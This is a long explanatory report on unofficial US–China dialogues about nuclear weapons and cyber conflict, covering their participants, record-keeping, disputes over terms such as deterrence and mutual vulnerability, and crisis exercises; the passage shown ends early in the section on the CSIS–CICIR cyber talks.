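# US–China unofficial dialogues on nuclear weapons and cyber conflict, and what they imply for AI

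## What unofficial dialogues are and who takes part in them

Since the late 1980s, American and Chinese scientists, scholars and retired officials have met privately to discuss nuclear weapons, and since about 2009 similar groups have discussed conflict in cyberspace. Serving diplomats and military officers have often joined them. The main nuclear series ran from 2004 to 2019. The two governments held no sustained official talks on nuclear strategy in those years, so the meetings gave Americans a rare chance to hear Chinese specialists explain their country's nuclear thinking at length. Nothing said at these meetings binds either government, and the scientists and retired officials who attend can achieve results only through people with the authority to make commitments. The two countries now also discuss artificial intelligence, both officially and unofficially, and the nuclear and cyber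 dialogues are the nearest precedent for those talks.

### The three tracks

Diplomats and scholars sort these contacts into "tracks". Track 1 covers official talks between governments, including secret ones such as Henry Kissinger's trips to Beijing in the early 1970s. Track 2 covers unofficial talks between academics, retired officials and other experts. Track 1.5 covers unofficial talks that serving officials or military officers attend in a private capacity, meaning they speak for themselves and not for their ministries.

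In practice, the labels are imprecise. Peter Jones opens *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* by saying that the term is hard to define. Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar (2023), in *Track 2 Dialogues*, sort meetings partly by the participants' rank and include a Track 3 for grassroots groups. Wheeler (2014), in *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, found no firm rule for telling Track 1.5 from Track 2. Wheeler gives the example of the Beijing and Hawaii dialogues, the nuclear series that ran until 2019. They began as Track 2, with a few officials among the Americans. The number of officials grew, and by November 2013, when some eighty-five experts, officials and observers met in Beijing, "Track 1.5" had become the more accurate label, although the series had never formally changed its status.

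Founders Pledge funds such talks. Its *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* treats the term "Track 1.5" as of little use, because Chinese participants attend only with the Communist Party's permission and so are never wholly unofficial.

The name "Track 2" comes from *Foreign Policy According to Freud* (Davidson and Montville, 1981), an article in the journal *Foreign Policy*. It built on the work of the social psychologist Herbert Kelman, who held that clashing interests and ideologies start most international conflicts but psychological barriers help keep them going. William Davidson ran an institute for psychiatry and foreign affairs. Joseph Montville was an American diplomat who, according to Wheeler, wanted a way around the sterile formal negotiations over Israel and the Palestinians. They described Track 2 as "unofficial, non-structured interaction", open-minded and often altruistic,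 and assumed that appeals to good will and reason could ease a conflict. They also thought Americans and Russians could usefully discuss strategic arms this way. *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (Global Brief, 2015) points out that the practice is older than the term, as American and Soviet scientists had been meeting at the Pugwash conferences since the 1950s.

Participants in the nuclear talks with China showed little of that altruism. They came with mixed motives, Wheeler observed, often to push their own views, and members of the American delegation contradicted one another in front of their hosts. In 1987 Montville added a rule that unofficial talks are in no way a substitute for official ones. That rule has lasted better than the altruism, and Montville repeated it in 2006 in *Track Two Diplomacy*. Unofficial talks are meant to help leaders by exploring possible solutions out of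 public view, without the bargaining that formal negotiation requires.

### How a meeting works

A dialogue typically holds one round a year, lasting two or three days. Experts present papers in plenary sessions, which alternate with smaller groups, working meals and receptions. The press is excluded, and the Chatham House rule applies, so participants may use what they hear but may not attribute it to anyone by name. Santoro and Gromoll (2020), two long-time participants in the Beijing and Hawaii dialogues, recall in their review *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* that the organisers opened each round by reminding everyone that they spoke in a private capacity. American officials repeated this before their own remarks, though everyone understood that it did not mean complete freedom. The American organisers consulted the State Department and the Pentagon beforehand on timing,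 substance and message, and Chinese participants have told Americans that they hold their own coordination sessions.

Much of the useful talk happens outside the formal sessions. Chinese participants tend to read out the official line in those sessions and speak more candidly afterwards, and organisers interviewed by Founders Pledge said the real progress happens "at the bar". Breakout groups and tabletop exercises, in which participants act out an imagined crisis, also helped people speak more freely at the Beijing and Hawaii dialogues. Interpreters, where the organisers can afford them, normally cover the organised sessions but not the meals, and most of the Americans speak no Chinese, so the frankest conversations depend on how well the Chinese participants speak English.

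According to Founders Pledge, a session usually costs $100,000 to $300,000, which covers hotels, meeting rooms and the briefings before and after. Private foundations pay for some dialogues. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), a Pentagon body that deals with weapons of mass destruction, paid for almost all of the Beijing and Hawaii series.

The American organisers also wrote the public reports on the meetings. For the Beijing and Hawaii dialogues, the organisers were the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, and the Naval Postgraduate School in California. They published some reports and withheld others, and they briefed government staff in Washington and at the military commands responsible for the Pacific and for nuclear forces. Most of what the public knows about Chinese statements at these meetings therefore comes from American summaries that don't name the speakers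 and were written by people with a stake in the series.

### How an idea gets from a meeting into policy

Practitioners call this step transfer. Some use the word broadly. Fisher and colleagues, for example, quote a definition that covers any spread of a dialogue's effects to other groups, practices or policies. In the narrower sense that matters for nuclear and cyber policy, transfer means that an idea or finding from unofficial talks enters government policy.

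Information from the dialogues most often reaches governments through participants, who go home and tell officials what they heard. Both sides expect this even when no official was present. An official may also ask a participant to raise an idea, to see how the other side reacts before any diplomat risks proposing it.

Participants can also carry an idea into office themselves. RAND's *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), Dalia Dassa Kaye's study of unofficial talks in the Middle East and South Asia, gives the case of a Pakistani general who took part in several dialogues, published a book in favour of cooperative security and then became ambassador to Washington. Where officials attend in person, no go-between is necessary. Indian policymakers who had sat in on workshops reworked a proposal by outsiders into an Indian initiative, for a body to monitor the confidence-building measures between India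 and Pakistan. (A confidence-building measure is a step, such as advance notice of a missile test, by which two states reassure each other.)

Governments may also adopt a text or measure that the experts worked out. India and Pakistan now notify each other of ballistic missile tests under an agreement that unofficial groups had discussed first. Kaye found that concepts from unofficial talks influenced parts of the Israel–Jordan peace treaty. Very occasionally, a whole dialogue becomes official. The Oslo Accords of 1993 between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization grew out of contacts that a Norwegian scholar had started.

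These are the successes, but Kaye generally found that such talks rarely change policy dramatically. They do more to change how a circle of influential people thinks. *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy* (2009) compares unofficial talks on two Israeli–Palestinian issues, water and Jerusalem, and also found that they affected the process of negotiation more than its outcome. They affected the outcome once, when the participants had carried out their plan for transferring people and ideas into the negotiations well, the negotiators were open to outside information and the political will existed. Uneven transfer was an obstacle.

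### Who the participants are

It is reasonable to worry that unofficial dialogues between the United States and China are uneven, because the two sides' participants have different relationships with their governments. China set up its foreign policy institutes on the Soviet model, each with a government sponsor. The institutes received tasks from above and sent reports back up the hierarchy. In *Chinese Civilian Foreign Policy Research Institutes* (2002), Glaser and Saunders described a livelier system in which institutes held joint seminars and competed for leaders' attention, but still sent their reports upward and seldom shared them with each other.

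The main Chinese partner in the cyber talks is the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR). Glaser and Saunders place it under the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, and say it has direct channels to every member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body. *Profile of MSS-Affiliated PRC Foreign Policy Think Tank CICIR* (2011), by the Open Source Center, a US government office that analysed foreign media, notes that CICIR's website mentions only "relevant government departments" as recipients of its research. Mainland media rarely acknowledge the tie, though in 2009 a magazine of the state news agency Xinhua described CICIR as "subordinate" to the ministry. The finer details come from two sensationalist Hong Kong magazines, which agreed that CICIR does intelligence research for the ministry. *Cheng Ming* called it the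 ministry's Eighth Bureau, but *Chien Shao* reported that it had instead been the eighth bureau of the Central Investigation Department, an older Communist Party body that became part of the new ministry in 1983. The link itself is hardly in doubt. The translation website of CICIR's American partner in the cyber talks, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, also describes CICIR as a bureau of the ministry.

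The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) helped run the Beijing and Hawaii dialogues. Xinhua announced it in August 2001 as China's first non-governmental organisation for disarmament. A vice premier and a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, attended the opening, and the vice premier said its purpose was to convey China's "principled stance and policy" to the world. Santoro and Gromoll link CACDA to the foreign ministry, and Glaser and Saunders place its secretariat at the ministry's research arm, the China Institute of International Studies. Wheeler instead reports that this institute belongs to military intelligence, but concedes that not all American specialists agree. The most likely explanation seems to be confusion with the similarly named China Institute for International Strategic Studies.

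Three further bodies bring in the armed forces and the weapons laboratories:

- Former officers founded the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies (CFISS), the other Chinese partner in the Beijing and Hawaii dialogues. Wheeler writes only that it "reportedly" has close connections with the military. Santoro and Gromoll state flatly that it is affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.
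- The Academy of Military Science needs no such hedging, since it is part of the PLA. Its researchers write reports for the Central Military Commission and help to draft China's defence white papers. Major General Yao Yunzhu, a frequent participant in the nuclear talks, directed its centre on relations with America when Wheeler wrote.
- The Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control meets a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences. Hu Side, its chairman at the time of Wheeler's study, had earlier headed the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons.

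American participants are freer than their Chinese counterparts, though less independent of government than the phrase "think tank" suggests. RAND, which helped to organise the early Beijing rounds, does research for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Staff and the US intelligence agencies, as well as for foundations. The Naval Postgraduate School is part of the US Navy, and DTRA funded the Pacific Forum's dialogues. An American institute can lose a contract, but no ministry dictates its positions, and one regular host of Track 2 workshops with Chinese scientists, the Union of Concerned Scientists, is a long-standing critic of US nuclear policy. The Chinese arrangement does have some advantage in getting ideas to government, because a report written inside the hierarchy already has a reader higher up, whereas an American expert has to find one.

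### The nuclear and cyber terms

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. With nuclear weapons, this usually depends on the threat of retaliation. A country has a second-strike capability if it can still retaliate after a nuclear attack. This requires weapons that would survive the attack, such as missiles moved by road, hidden in tunnels or carried on submarines. When two countries both have this capability, their situation is called mutual vulnerability.

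Missile defence, the use of interceptors to shoot down incoming missiles, can undermine a small nuclear force's ability to deter. In a hypothetical case, a country has 100 missiles and an enemy's surprise attack destroys 90. The remaining ten may well be enough to deter the enemy, unless it can intercept all ten. A country with 1,000 missiles would have 100 left after an equally effective attack, and the same interceptors would hardly matter. American participants in the Beijing and Hawaii dialogues explained many times that US defences were limited and aimed at North Korea. Their Chinese counterparts saw them as part of a plan to disarm China, in which the US would strike first and then intercept the surviving missiles.

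Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has declared a policy of no first use, meaning that it would use nuclear weapons only after a nuclear attack. The United States has never made the same promise in its Nuclear Posture Review, the government's periodic public statement of nuclear policy. American participants defended the refusal by arguing that some ambiguity helps deterrence and that allies under US protection need reassurance. The term "strategic stability" also causes constant confusion, because most American experts use it to mean low incentives to strike first or enter an arms race, while many Chinese experts use it to mean the state of the whole relationship.

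Cyber conflict adds the problem of attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack. Investigators can often trace an intrusion to particular machines and tools. But intruders route their traffic through other countries, and linking a machine to a person, and that person to a government that gave the order, tends to depend on secret intelligence. An accusing government must then either reveal its sources or ask others to believe it without seeing the evidence.

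The difference between espionage and attack is also central to the talks. Espionage copies information and leaves the system running, while an attack alters, disrupts or destroys data or the equipment it controls. States routinely spy on one another and regard attacks as far more serious, yet both begin with hidden access to another's network. An engineer who discovers an intruder in a power company's control system cannot tell from the access alone whether the intruder is spying or preparing a blackout.

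### Telling whether a meeting mattered

If an expert proposes a measure at a dialogue and a government adopts it three years later, the sequence alone is weak evidence that the dialogue influenced the decision. Crediting the dialogue would require showing how the idea reached an official and that the government would not have acted the same way without the dialogue.

A story about Kissinger shows how hard it is to tell whether a dialogue changed policy. In Prague in 1967, a Czech with ties to intelligence, whom he met through contacts from the Pugwash conferences, told him that Soviet leaders feared a rapprochement between Washington and Beijing. Two years later Kissinger became national security adviser, and he then helped bring about that rapprochement. The historian Niall Ferguson credits Pugwash with helping to plant the idea. Founders Pledge, which retells the story and has good reason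 to favor it, doubts that Pugwash made the difference, because Kissinger knew the history of Europe's balance of power and the opening might have been obvious to anyone in his post.

The evidence is thinner for the talks with China. In 2014 Wheeler found no office in the United States that recorded the results of all the nuclear dialogues, and Americans do not know how the Chinese authorities handle what their participants bring home. Santoro (2022), in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, asked whether the talks he had helped to run had moved the governments closer to official dialogue or had been mere talking shops, and judged the question "most certainly unanswerable". That may be too pessimistic, because smaller effects can leave traces that researchers can look for, such as a shared definition in an official glossary, a notification rule or a participant's appointment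 to office. But even when researchers find such a trace, it is hard to know whether an unofficial meeting caused it.

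## Meeting records of the nuclear talks, 1988 to 2026

The longest-running series began in 1988, when the Committee on International Security and Arms Control, a body of the US National Academies, first met the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control. It was still going more than thirty years later, after most of the younger series had stopped. *Taking Stock* (Roberts 2020) collects two American and two Chinese accounts of the nuclear talks, which supply much of the chronology. Brad Roberts had been the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear and missile defence policy, and attended most of the Beijing and Hawaii dialogues. One of the Chinese contributors was Yao Yunzhu, a PLA general who had spoken at many of those dialogues and had since retired.

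In 1994 the US Departments of State and Energy began setting up scientific contacts with China to support American policy on arms control and non-proliferation (stopping more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons). The two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories then held technical exchanges from 1996 to 1998. The US government ended them while a House of Representatives committee led by Christopher Cox was investigating China's acquisition of American military technology. The committee's 1999 report alleged that China had spied on the American weapons laboratories. Yao implies that the report came before the exchanges ended. Roberts says they ended amid the committee's allegations, which fits the dates better.

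In the early Beijing and Hawaii meetings, Americans argued that practical cooperation among specialists creates confidence that gradually reaches leaders. Chinese participants replied that confidence has to start at the top, and cited the laboratory exchanges as proof that cooperation without it can backfire. In June 2014 a Hawaii meeting considered new technical exchanges on verification, the methods for checking that a country is keeping an arms control agreement. *U.S.-China Strategic Dialogue, Phase VIII Report* (Glosny, Twomey and Jacobs, 2014) records a Chinese participant saying that China's laboratory community still took a negative view of such contacts. The report also notes that seven months earlier, in Beijing, experts from those same laboratories had wanted to go deeper into verification. The scientists may have been less aggrieved than the people who spoke for them.

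In 1998, the year the laboratory exchanges stopped, the State Department began sponsoring a conference on arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation at the Monterey Institute in California. It brought together diplomats and outside technical experts until 2016. In 2002, Bates Gill of CSIS convened an informal roundtable in Beijing that covered deterrence between the two countries. It went well enough that Gill and other participants lobbied in Washington for a regular series. Donald Rumsfeld, then secretary of defence, wanted the two militaries to "demystify" themselves to each other, and Roberts presents this as the purpose of the dialogue that DTRA agreed to fund. But Rumsfeld first used the word in public in 2005, a year after the dialogue's first meeting, so it describes the dialogue's aim better than its origin.

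### The Beijing and Hawaii dialogues

Between April 2004 and the middle of 2019 the two sides met 22 times, 11 times in Beijing and 11 in Hawaii. DTRA spent about $5 million over those 15 years, or roughly $227,000 a meeting. The Hawaii meetings seem to have cost less than average. *US-China Strategic Dialogue, Phase VI* (Lindsey, Glosny and Twomey, 2011) gives a project cost of $178,903 for the June 2011 meeting in Honolulu, and *U.S.-China Strategic Dialogue, Phase VII Report* (Glosny, Twomey and Jacobs, 2013) gives $174,937 for the meeting on Maui a year later.

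The first Beijing meeting had 29 participants, who presented formal papers and then took questions. The first Hawaii meeting, held in Honolulu in August 2005, followed the same format. From 2009, the Beijing meetings grew to more than 80 participants. According to Yao, the Chinese team then represented almost all of the country's nuclear policy and research community, including officers from the General Staff and the armaments department, diplomats, weapons scientists and Ministry of Commerce officials. The Americans responded by sending senior officials from the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, and retired four-star officers who had commanded US nuclear or Pacific forces.

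Among the newcomers to the talks, the Second Artillery mattered most to the Americans. This branch of the PLA, since renamed the Rocket Force, operates China's land-based nuclear missiles. Its officers did not attend the first few rounds. From about 2009 they sat along the back wall and rarely spoke. Retired officers later moved to the table, followed by serving ones, and some presented papers on the force's strategy and operations that Santoro and Gromoll considered valuable. No officers from the force attended the last Hawaii meeting, in 2019.

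The Hawaii meetings stayed smaller, with a higher proportion of academics. Nine Chinese and more than twenty American participants attended in 2011, and thirteen Chinese and more than twenty-five Americans in 2014. CACDA, the arms control association with ties to the foreign ministry, became co-host in 2012. Glosny and colleagues credit CACDA with raising the level of the Chinese delegation and securing support for discussing certain topics. Outer space appeared on the agenda for the first time that year, and only because Chinese officials and military-affiliated institutes had permitted it. The Chinese paper on space contained more official boilerplate than the papers on nuclear weapons, a subject participants had already discussed for years.

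The accounts disagree on some details:

- **Number and place of meetings.** More than 40 people attended a round in Washington on 22 and 23 March 2017, according to Pacific Forum's *China-US Dialogue on Strategic Nuclear Dynamics* (2019). Santoro and Gromoll list it separately from the eleven Beijing rounds, so the usual total of 22 appears to leave it out.
- **The tenth Beijing round.** Pacific Forum's *10th China-US Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue* (2016) dates it to 13 and 14 June 2016. Santoro and Gromoll put it under December, probably the month the report came out.
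- **The last Hawaii round.** Santoro and Gromoll place it in May 2019, Yao in June.
- **Frequency.** The organisers called the Hawaii series annual, but the seventh "annual" session took place in June 2012 and the eighth in June 2014.

### How the organisers recorded the meetings

These discrepancies are minor, but they suggest that record-keeping was loose. Roberts, who drew on the reports to the sponsor and on private notes, found that no single source held the full set of reports. The organisers also wrote with their sponsor, DTRA, in mind. Lindsey and colleagues explained at the start of their report that DTRA wanted a better American understanding of Chinese nuclear strategy and capabilities and, more broadly, stronger American deterrence. Glosny and colleagues accordingly organised their 2014 account around "Chinese perceptions and statements". These documents cover Chinese objections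 to missile defence in much more detail than how the Chinese participants received the Americans' explanations.

The public versions are also incomplete. In 2013 Glosny and colleagues wrote that government staff and others with clearance could request a more detailed report. The Chinese side did not sign off on the American reports. *US-China Strategic Nuclear Relations* (Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro, 2015), which covers the ninth Beijing round, is subtitled "US Perspectives" and says it is "not a consensus document".

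The reports are good evidence that somebody made a given statement, but not that it was true or that the speaker had any authority to make it. They can sometimes also show that a statement was new, because several of the writers attended year after year and compared one round with the last. In 2014 American participants said they worried that China kept nuclear and conventional missiles together, so that an attack on the conventional ones might destroy nuclear ones by mistake and set off a nuclear war. The Chinese participants flatly denied this. Roberts recalls that when the Americans raised the same worry in the dialogue's later years, they were told it reinforced China's confidence in its decision to place the missiles together. Both accounts may be accurate. As Glosny and colleagues observed, nobody in 2014 had specified whether "together" meant in the same firing unit or on the same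 base, and a Chinese missile base can cover a very large area.

### What changed in the room

Both sides spent much of the early meetings reciting familiar national positions. The Chinese participants largely dismissed the idea that a war over Taiwan could become nuclear, and many Americans concluded that the Chinese were not interested in the question. The Americans learned more in 2008, when, in Roberts's words, China's internal debate about no first use "erupted in front of us". Chinese participants disclosed that a high-level review had considered whether to keep the policy, drop it or attach conditions. Party leaders had kept it. They had also decided to respond to any weakness in the deterrent first by improving the quality of China's forces, because a large increase in numbers would be hard to reconcile with China's claim to be rising peacefully. Chinese experts also argued among themselves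 about whether deterrence required the ability to "rain thousands" of warheads on the United States or only required leaving Washington unsure that it could stop every warhead.

Such arguments became more common. At Honolulu in 2011, one Chinese participant described an experimental American hypersonic glider as a space weapon, and Chinese colleagues joined the Americans in correcting the mistake. Others disagreed about whether arms control talks should include India, Pakistan and Israel. Some feared including them would legitimise their arsenals, and others thought India's might become too large to ignore. Lindsey and colleagues also heard that the foreign ministry had asked the PLA how far the United States and Russia would have to cut their arsenals before China could join negotiations. President Hu Jintao had promised in 2010 that China would join "when conditions are right", and officials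 now had to work out what those conditions were.

In 2012 a participant suggested a figure of between 900 and 1,000 warheads, but without much authority. Two estimates of what China needed for its own deterrent are more revealing. One well-connected Chinese participant in 2012 gave a "personal opinion" that a single warhead able to get through American missile defences would be enough. Two years later another reasoned that China would need 300 missiles if the defences could intercept 200, and 600 if they could intercept 500. This implied that 100 had to get through, a far higher requirement than the Americans had heard in earlier rounds. These were remarks by two individuals at separate meetings, which is too little evidence to conclude that policy had changed. Under the 2014 reasoning, however, the size of China's arsenal depends explicitly on American defences and has no upper limit, and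 participants that year confirmed the lack of a limit.

The talks varied in frankness and tone. The 2011 meeting was open, but in 2012 Chinese participants answered many questions about crises by repeating the no-first-use pledge, which Glosny and colleagues thought had blocked concrete discussion. The Americans arrived at the June 2014 meeting expecting an argument, because China was in confrontations with its neighbours at sea and the United States had just indicted PLA officers for hacking. Instead, one Chinese participant told them, "We don't oppose continued U.S. presence; we don't challenge primacy." Eight months later, at the larger Beijing meeting, participants complained that American security guarantees to allies "molest" Chinese interests. A single quotation from either meeting would give a misleading idea of Chinese opinion.

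Participants disagree about when the decline began. Yao describes the years from 2009 to 2017 as a golden period that ended when the Trump administration took office. Roberts saw the limits of the process by 2009, when the two sides had compiled a long list of misperceptions that neither government's leaders appeared interested in correcting. Participants also disagree about what the dialogue covered. Yao lists cyber operations and artificial intelligence among the technologies discussed, while Li Bin, a physicist turned arms control scholar who also wrote for the volume, says that new technologies other than missile defence received little or no attention. The agenda for April 2018, in Pacific Forum's *10th U.S.-China Strategic Dialogue* (2019), allots ninety minutes to "new technologies" in general, after two full sessions on nuclear strategy and most of a day on North Korea.

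### The dispute over "deterrence"

The Americans opened the early meetings by saying that the United States and China deter each other, which they thought was obvious. The Chinese participants rejected this. They said China's strategy was purely defensive, coerced nobody and had developed independently of other countries' strategies. If it needed a name, they preferred "counter-deterrence", meaning that China's weapons existed to make an enemy's nuclear threats unbelievable and therefore useless for pressuring China.

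The objection was partly about history and partly about the word. Santoro and Gromoll explain that to their Chinese counterparts, "deterrence" suggested blackmail and compellence, which means forcing someone to act rather than discouraging them from acting. When Americans spoke of wanting to "strengthen deterrence", they meant making war less likely, but Chinese listeners looked alarmed because they heard a plan to intimidate them. "Strategic stability" caused similar trouble because some Chinese participants suspected that it meant keeping China in its place. The two sides needed four to five years to reach a working understanding of such basic terms.

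The scientists worked on the same problem in their own series of talks. In 2008 the National Academies committee and the Chinese Scientists Group published a joint English–Chinese and Chinese–English glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms. The glossary gave interpreters and negotiators translations that experts from both countries had accepted, and it is probably the most tangible product of any of the unofficial nuclear talks. But agreed translations could not settle what each government would do under a given term, and the Hawaii dialogue continued to work on vocabulary for several years.

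In 2011 the organisers chose nine terms from policy documents and expert writings, in consultation with several US government offices. They assigned each term to one Chinese and one American participant, who wrote a definition of a page or two before the meeting. Three small groups then discussed three terms each, and their chairs reported to everyone the next morning. The organisers wanted each side to see how the other used the terms, and were not seeking agreed definitions.

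Both sides agreed that an "arms race" meant a rapid build-up in which each country reacts to the other. The Americans thought countries mostly entered arms races because they felt they had to respond to a threat, while Chinese participants tended to reserve the term for two roughly equal powers that had chosen to compete for supremacy. By the Chinese definition, China could expand its much smaller arsenal in response to American missile defences and still truthfully say it was not in an arms race. An American official who didn't know about this difference might well think the statement dishonest.

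The 2012 meeting discussed more difficult terms, including "nuclear signalling", which covers steps such as putting missiles on alert to show an opponent that one is serious. Chinese participants said that China did not do this, because they associated signalling with the coercion China had suffered in the 1950s. When the Americans pointed to PLA writings that described raising the alert level of nuclear forces, the Chinese participants replied that this was at most "reactive signalling", and that in any case it made the forces more ready. Two years later a Chinese participant listed possible "anti-coercion operations" for a crisis, including raising the alert level, test-firing missiles and announcing nuclear targets. The Americans warned that such steps could provoke the escalation they were meant to prevent, but the Chinese participants denied that the steps were escalatory.

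That last list came from *The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, a Chinese military text. In 2011 several Chinese participants had insisted that the book was not authoritative, and one had called its publication a mistake. Many of the Americans did not believe them, and the 2014 episode partly supports their doubts. The vocabulary work had succeeded in one respect, since the two sides had started out stuck on the meaning of a single word and could now disagree about a specific action in a crisis.

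### Mutual vulnerability as a fact and as a declaration

At almost every session the Chinese side asked whether the United States accepted that China could retaliate after an American attack. The question reflected a fear of a disarming first strike backed by missile defences, which Chinese experts described as an American search for "absolute security". Chinese participants said the far larger American arsenal did not in itself trouble them. They pointed out that the PLA's official dictionary defines parity as a condition in which both sides are vulnerable, whatever the size of their arsenals.

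American delegates, some of them veterans of arms control negotiations, readily conceded that mutual vulnerability with China was already an "objective fact". But they said no president could announce this to the public, to Congress or to allies such as Japan, which rely on American nuclear protection. Roberts records that some American policymakers also feared that Communist Party leaders, unlike the military experts at the talks, might see such a statement as appeasement and act more boldly in a crisis, assuming the United States would not dare respond.

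The most the Americans could offer was "strategic stability" with China, a phrase the Obama administration had adopted in 2010. The Chinese participants seemed partly satisfied, because the phrase could be read as a tacit admission of vulnerability. They came to distinguish between an America that silently tolerated its vulnerability and one that actively tried to escape it. But they kept asking for the declaration.

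The two sides exchanged information, and each side's position makes sense. The Americans could ask why China needed anyone to acknowledge vulnerability if it was already a fact. The Chinese were concerned that technology might change that fact in the future, and a president who had publicly accepted vulnerability would find it harder to pay for the defences that could end it. An American government would be reluctant to sign for the same reason.

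In 2014 a breakout group in Hawaii considered whether the two governments could at least issue a joint statement on strategic stability, with guidelines on which actions help or harm it. Participants from both countries liked the idea in principle but agreed that it was too early to discuss officially, in part because the Americans thought their government was unlikely to accept mutual vulnerability any time soon. The group recommended further unofficial work on definitions. After ten years of meetings, the experts had explained the disagreement thoroughly but had not found a way to resolve it.

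### Exercises and draft rules for a crisis

Chinese participants at first vetoed putting escalation and crisis management on the agenda. They regarded nuclear war as uncontrollable, so they saw little to gain from studying its stages. They said that if American weapons struck China's nuclear forces, China would have to fire all its surviving weapons or risk losing them. This worried American participants, because a country that has not thought about the steps between peace and all-out war may take one without realizing it.

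The organisers got round the veto by using tabletop exercises that could involve invented states, or India and Pakistan, so that nobody had to reveal a national plan. The 2012 Hawaii meeting took a similar approach, with a panel on recent nuclear developments in South Asia and their lessons for the United States and China. According to Santoro and Gromoll, the exercises led participants to discuss the mixing of nuclear and conventional missiles, attacks on satellites and possible American use of nuclear weapons for coercion. They also prompted a rare conversation about how one side's alert could tempt the other to strike first, but the Chinese participants were more withdrawn on these subjects than on others. The exercises are therefore better evidence of what the Chinese participants were willing to discuss than of what China would do.

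The clearest discovery concerned attacks on satellites. Some Chinese participants reasoned that American forces depend so heavily on satellites that destroying them quickly would make the United States back down. The Americans replied that it could have the opposite effect and might, in some circumstances, even justify a nuclear response. Their Chinese counterparts seemed incredulous. Santoro and Gromoll do not date the exchange, but the conference reports allow a partial check on whether Chinese participants came to understand the American view. In 2011 American participants explained that they would see attacks on space systems as strategic attacks. By 2012 Glosny and colleagues noticed an "emerging awareness" of this on the Chinese side. In 2014 one Chinese expert still proposed destroying GPS satellites to weaken American missile defences, but other participants recognised such attacks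 as highly escalatory. The participants had apparently learned something about the risk of escalation, but the reports contain no evidence that the PLA's planners had.

An exercise on the collapse of North Korea was less productive. When the leaders of the Chinese team were asked at a critical moment what China would do, they asked what the United States would recommend. The Americans reminded them that China had to speak for itself. The Chinese participants explained afterwards that China would have a problem if Pyongyang learned they were discussing its collapse with Americans. They did let slip that any American intervention would have to resemble the 1991 Gulf War, with limited aims and no attempt to overthrow the regime.

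The organisers met on Maui in April 2018 for another exercise on North Korea. Participants split into three groups, each led by one American and one Chinese expert. One group imagined that North Korea had given up its nuclear weapons within five years, another that the peninsula had settled into a "cold peace", and the third that a major military crisis was about to break out. The organisers asked participants to discuss a situation together instead of playing their own governments, so the design assumed less secrecy than the earlier exercise had.

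Participants also tried to turn such lessons into rules. An American drafted a joint statement on escalation in Beijing in November 2013, and a group in Hawaii examined it critically the following June. Under the draft, the two countries would acknowledge that conventional, space or cyber attacks on a country's nuclear systems could justify nuclear retaliation, and would say that they therefore intended to refrain from such attacks. Chinese participants objected that this would legitimise a nuclear response to a conventional attack, contrary to no first use. Some Americans feared that it would reward China for placing conventional missiles beside nuclear ones, since the pledge would then protect both. Neither side wanted to limit its freedom of action. Glosny and colleagues report that the surviving version dropped the pledge, and that each government would only recognise that attacking the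 other's nuclear systems with conventional weapons could make a war escalate. The group left the definition of a "nuclear system" for a later meeting.

### From 2019 to 2026

The contacts continued on a smaller scale when DTRA withdrew its support in 2019 and early 2020. Academics from the two countries held a Track 2 meeting in Beijing in the autumn of 2019. Chinese participants said that American reconnaissance flights near their coast could lead China to adjust the size of its nuclear force, and Santoro and Gromoll took these remarks to be coordinated. In September 2020, CACDA and Roberts's research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory held a two-day online workshop with about a dozen experts from each country to review the Beijing and Hawaii dialogues.

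The next substantial meeting took place in Shanghai in March 2024. Reuters revealed it that June and described it as the first resumption of such talks in five years, which leaves out the online workshop. Santoro organised the American side, about half a dozen former officials and scholars. The Chinese delegation consisted of scholars and analysts, several of them former PLA officers. The State Department knew about the meeting but did not take part. The group was small compared with the 80 people who used to gather in Beijing, and it included no serving American officials, which made it closer to the Track 2 format in which the series had started.

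The Americans asked whether China might use nuclear weapons, or threaten to, if it were losing a war over Taiwan. The Chinese delegates said it would not. Santoro told Reuters they were "absolutely convinced" China could win a conventional war over the island without nuclear weapons. The delegates also discussed whether China still held to its no-first-use policy.

This answer is less reassuring than it sounds, because the Americans had asked what China would do if it were losing, and the reply rested on confidence that it would win. In the early rounds, Chinese participants had given a different reason for discounting nuclear escalation over Taiwan, which was that they expected the certainty of Chinese retaliation to restrain the United States. Twenty years later, they were much more confident in China's conventional forces. Reuters's account of the exchange came from American delegates.

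Santoro said after Shanghai that further discussions were planned for 2025. Since 2024 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation in Washington, has run workshops on a narrower subject, the "fail-safe" measures that keep nuclear weapons from going off by accident or being used by mistake or without authority. It planned another workshop for October 2026. A government can review its own safeguards without disclosing how many weapons it has or conceding anything about vulnerability, the two demands that had stalled the Beijing and Hawaii dialogues.

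## Meeting records of the cyber talks since 2009

The main series of cyber talks started five years after the Beijing and Hawaii dialogues and left fewer records. In 2012 CSIS and its Chinese partner CICIR, the institute under China's civilian intelligence ministry, published a joint summary of where they agreed and disagreed. By contrast, the American organisers' reports on the nuclear talks never had a Chinese signatory. Most of the other evidence on the cyber talks comes from Americans, especially Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, who published short notes after the rounds of June 2012, January 2017 and November 2017. Segal named no speakers and cautioned that the Chinese participants did not all think alike.

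### How the CSIS–CICIR dialogue worked

According to RAND's *Getting to Yes with China in Cyberspace*, Beijing proposed these unofficial talks with a group of prominent Americans in 2009 because it wanted to counter growing American complaints about cyber espionage. The nuclear series, by contrast, had begun after American experts lobbied Washington for it.

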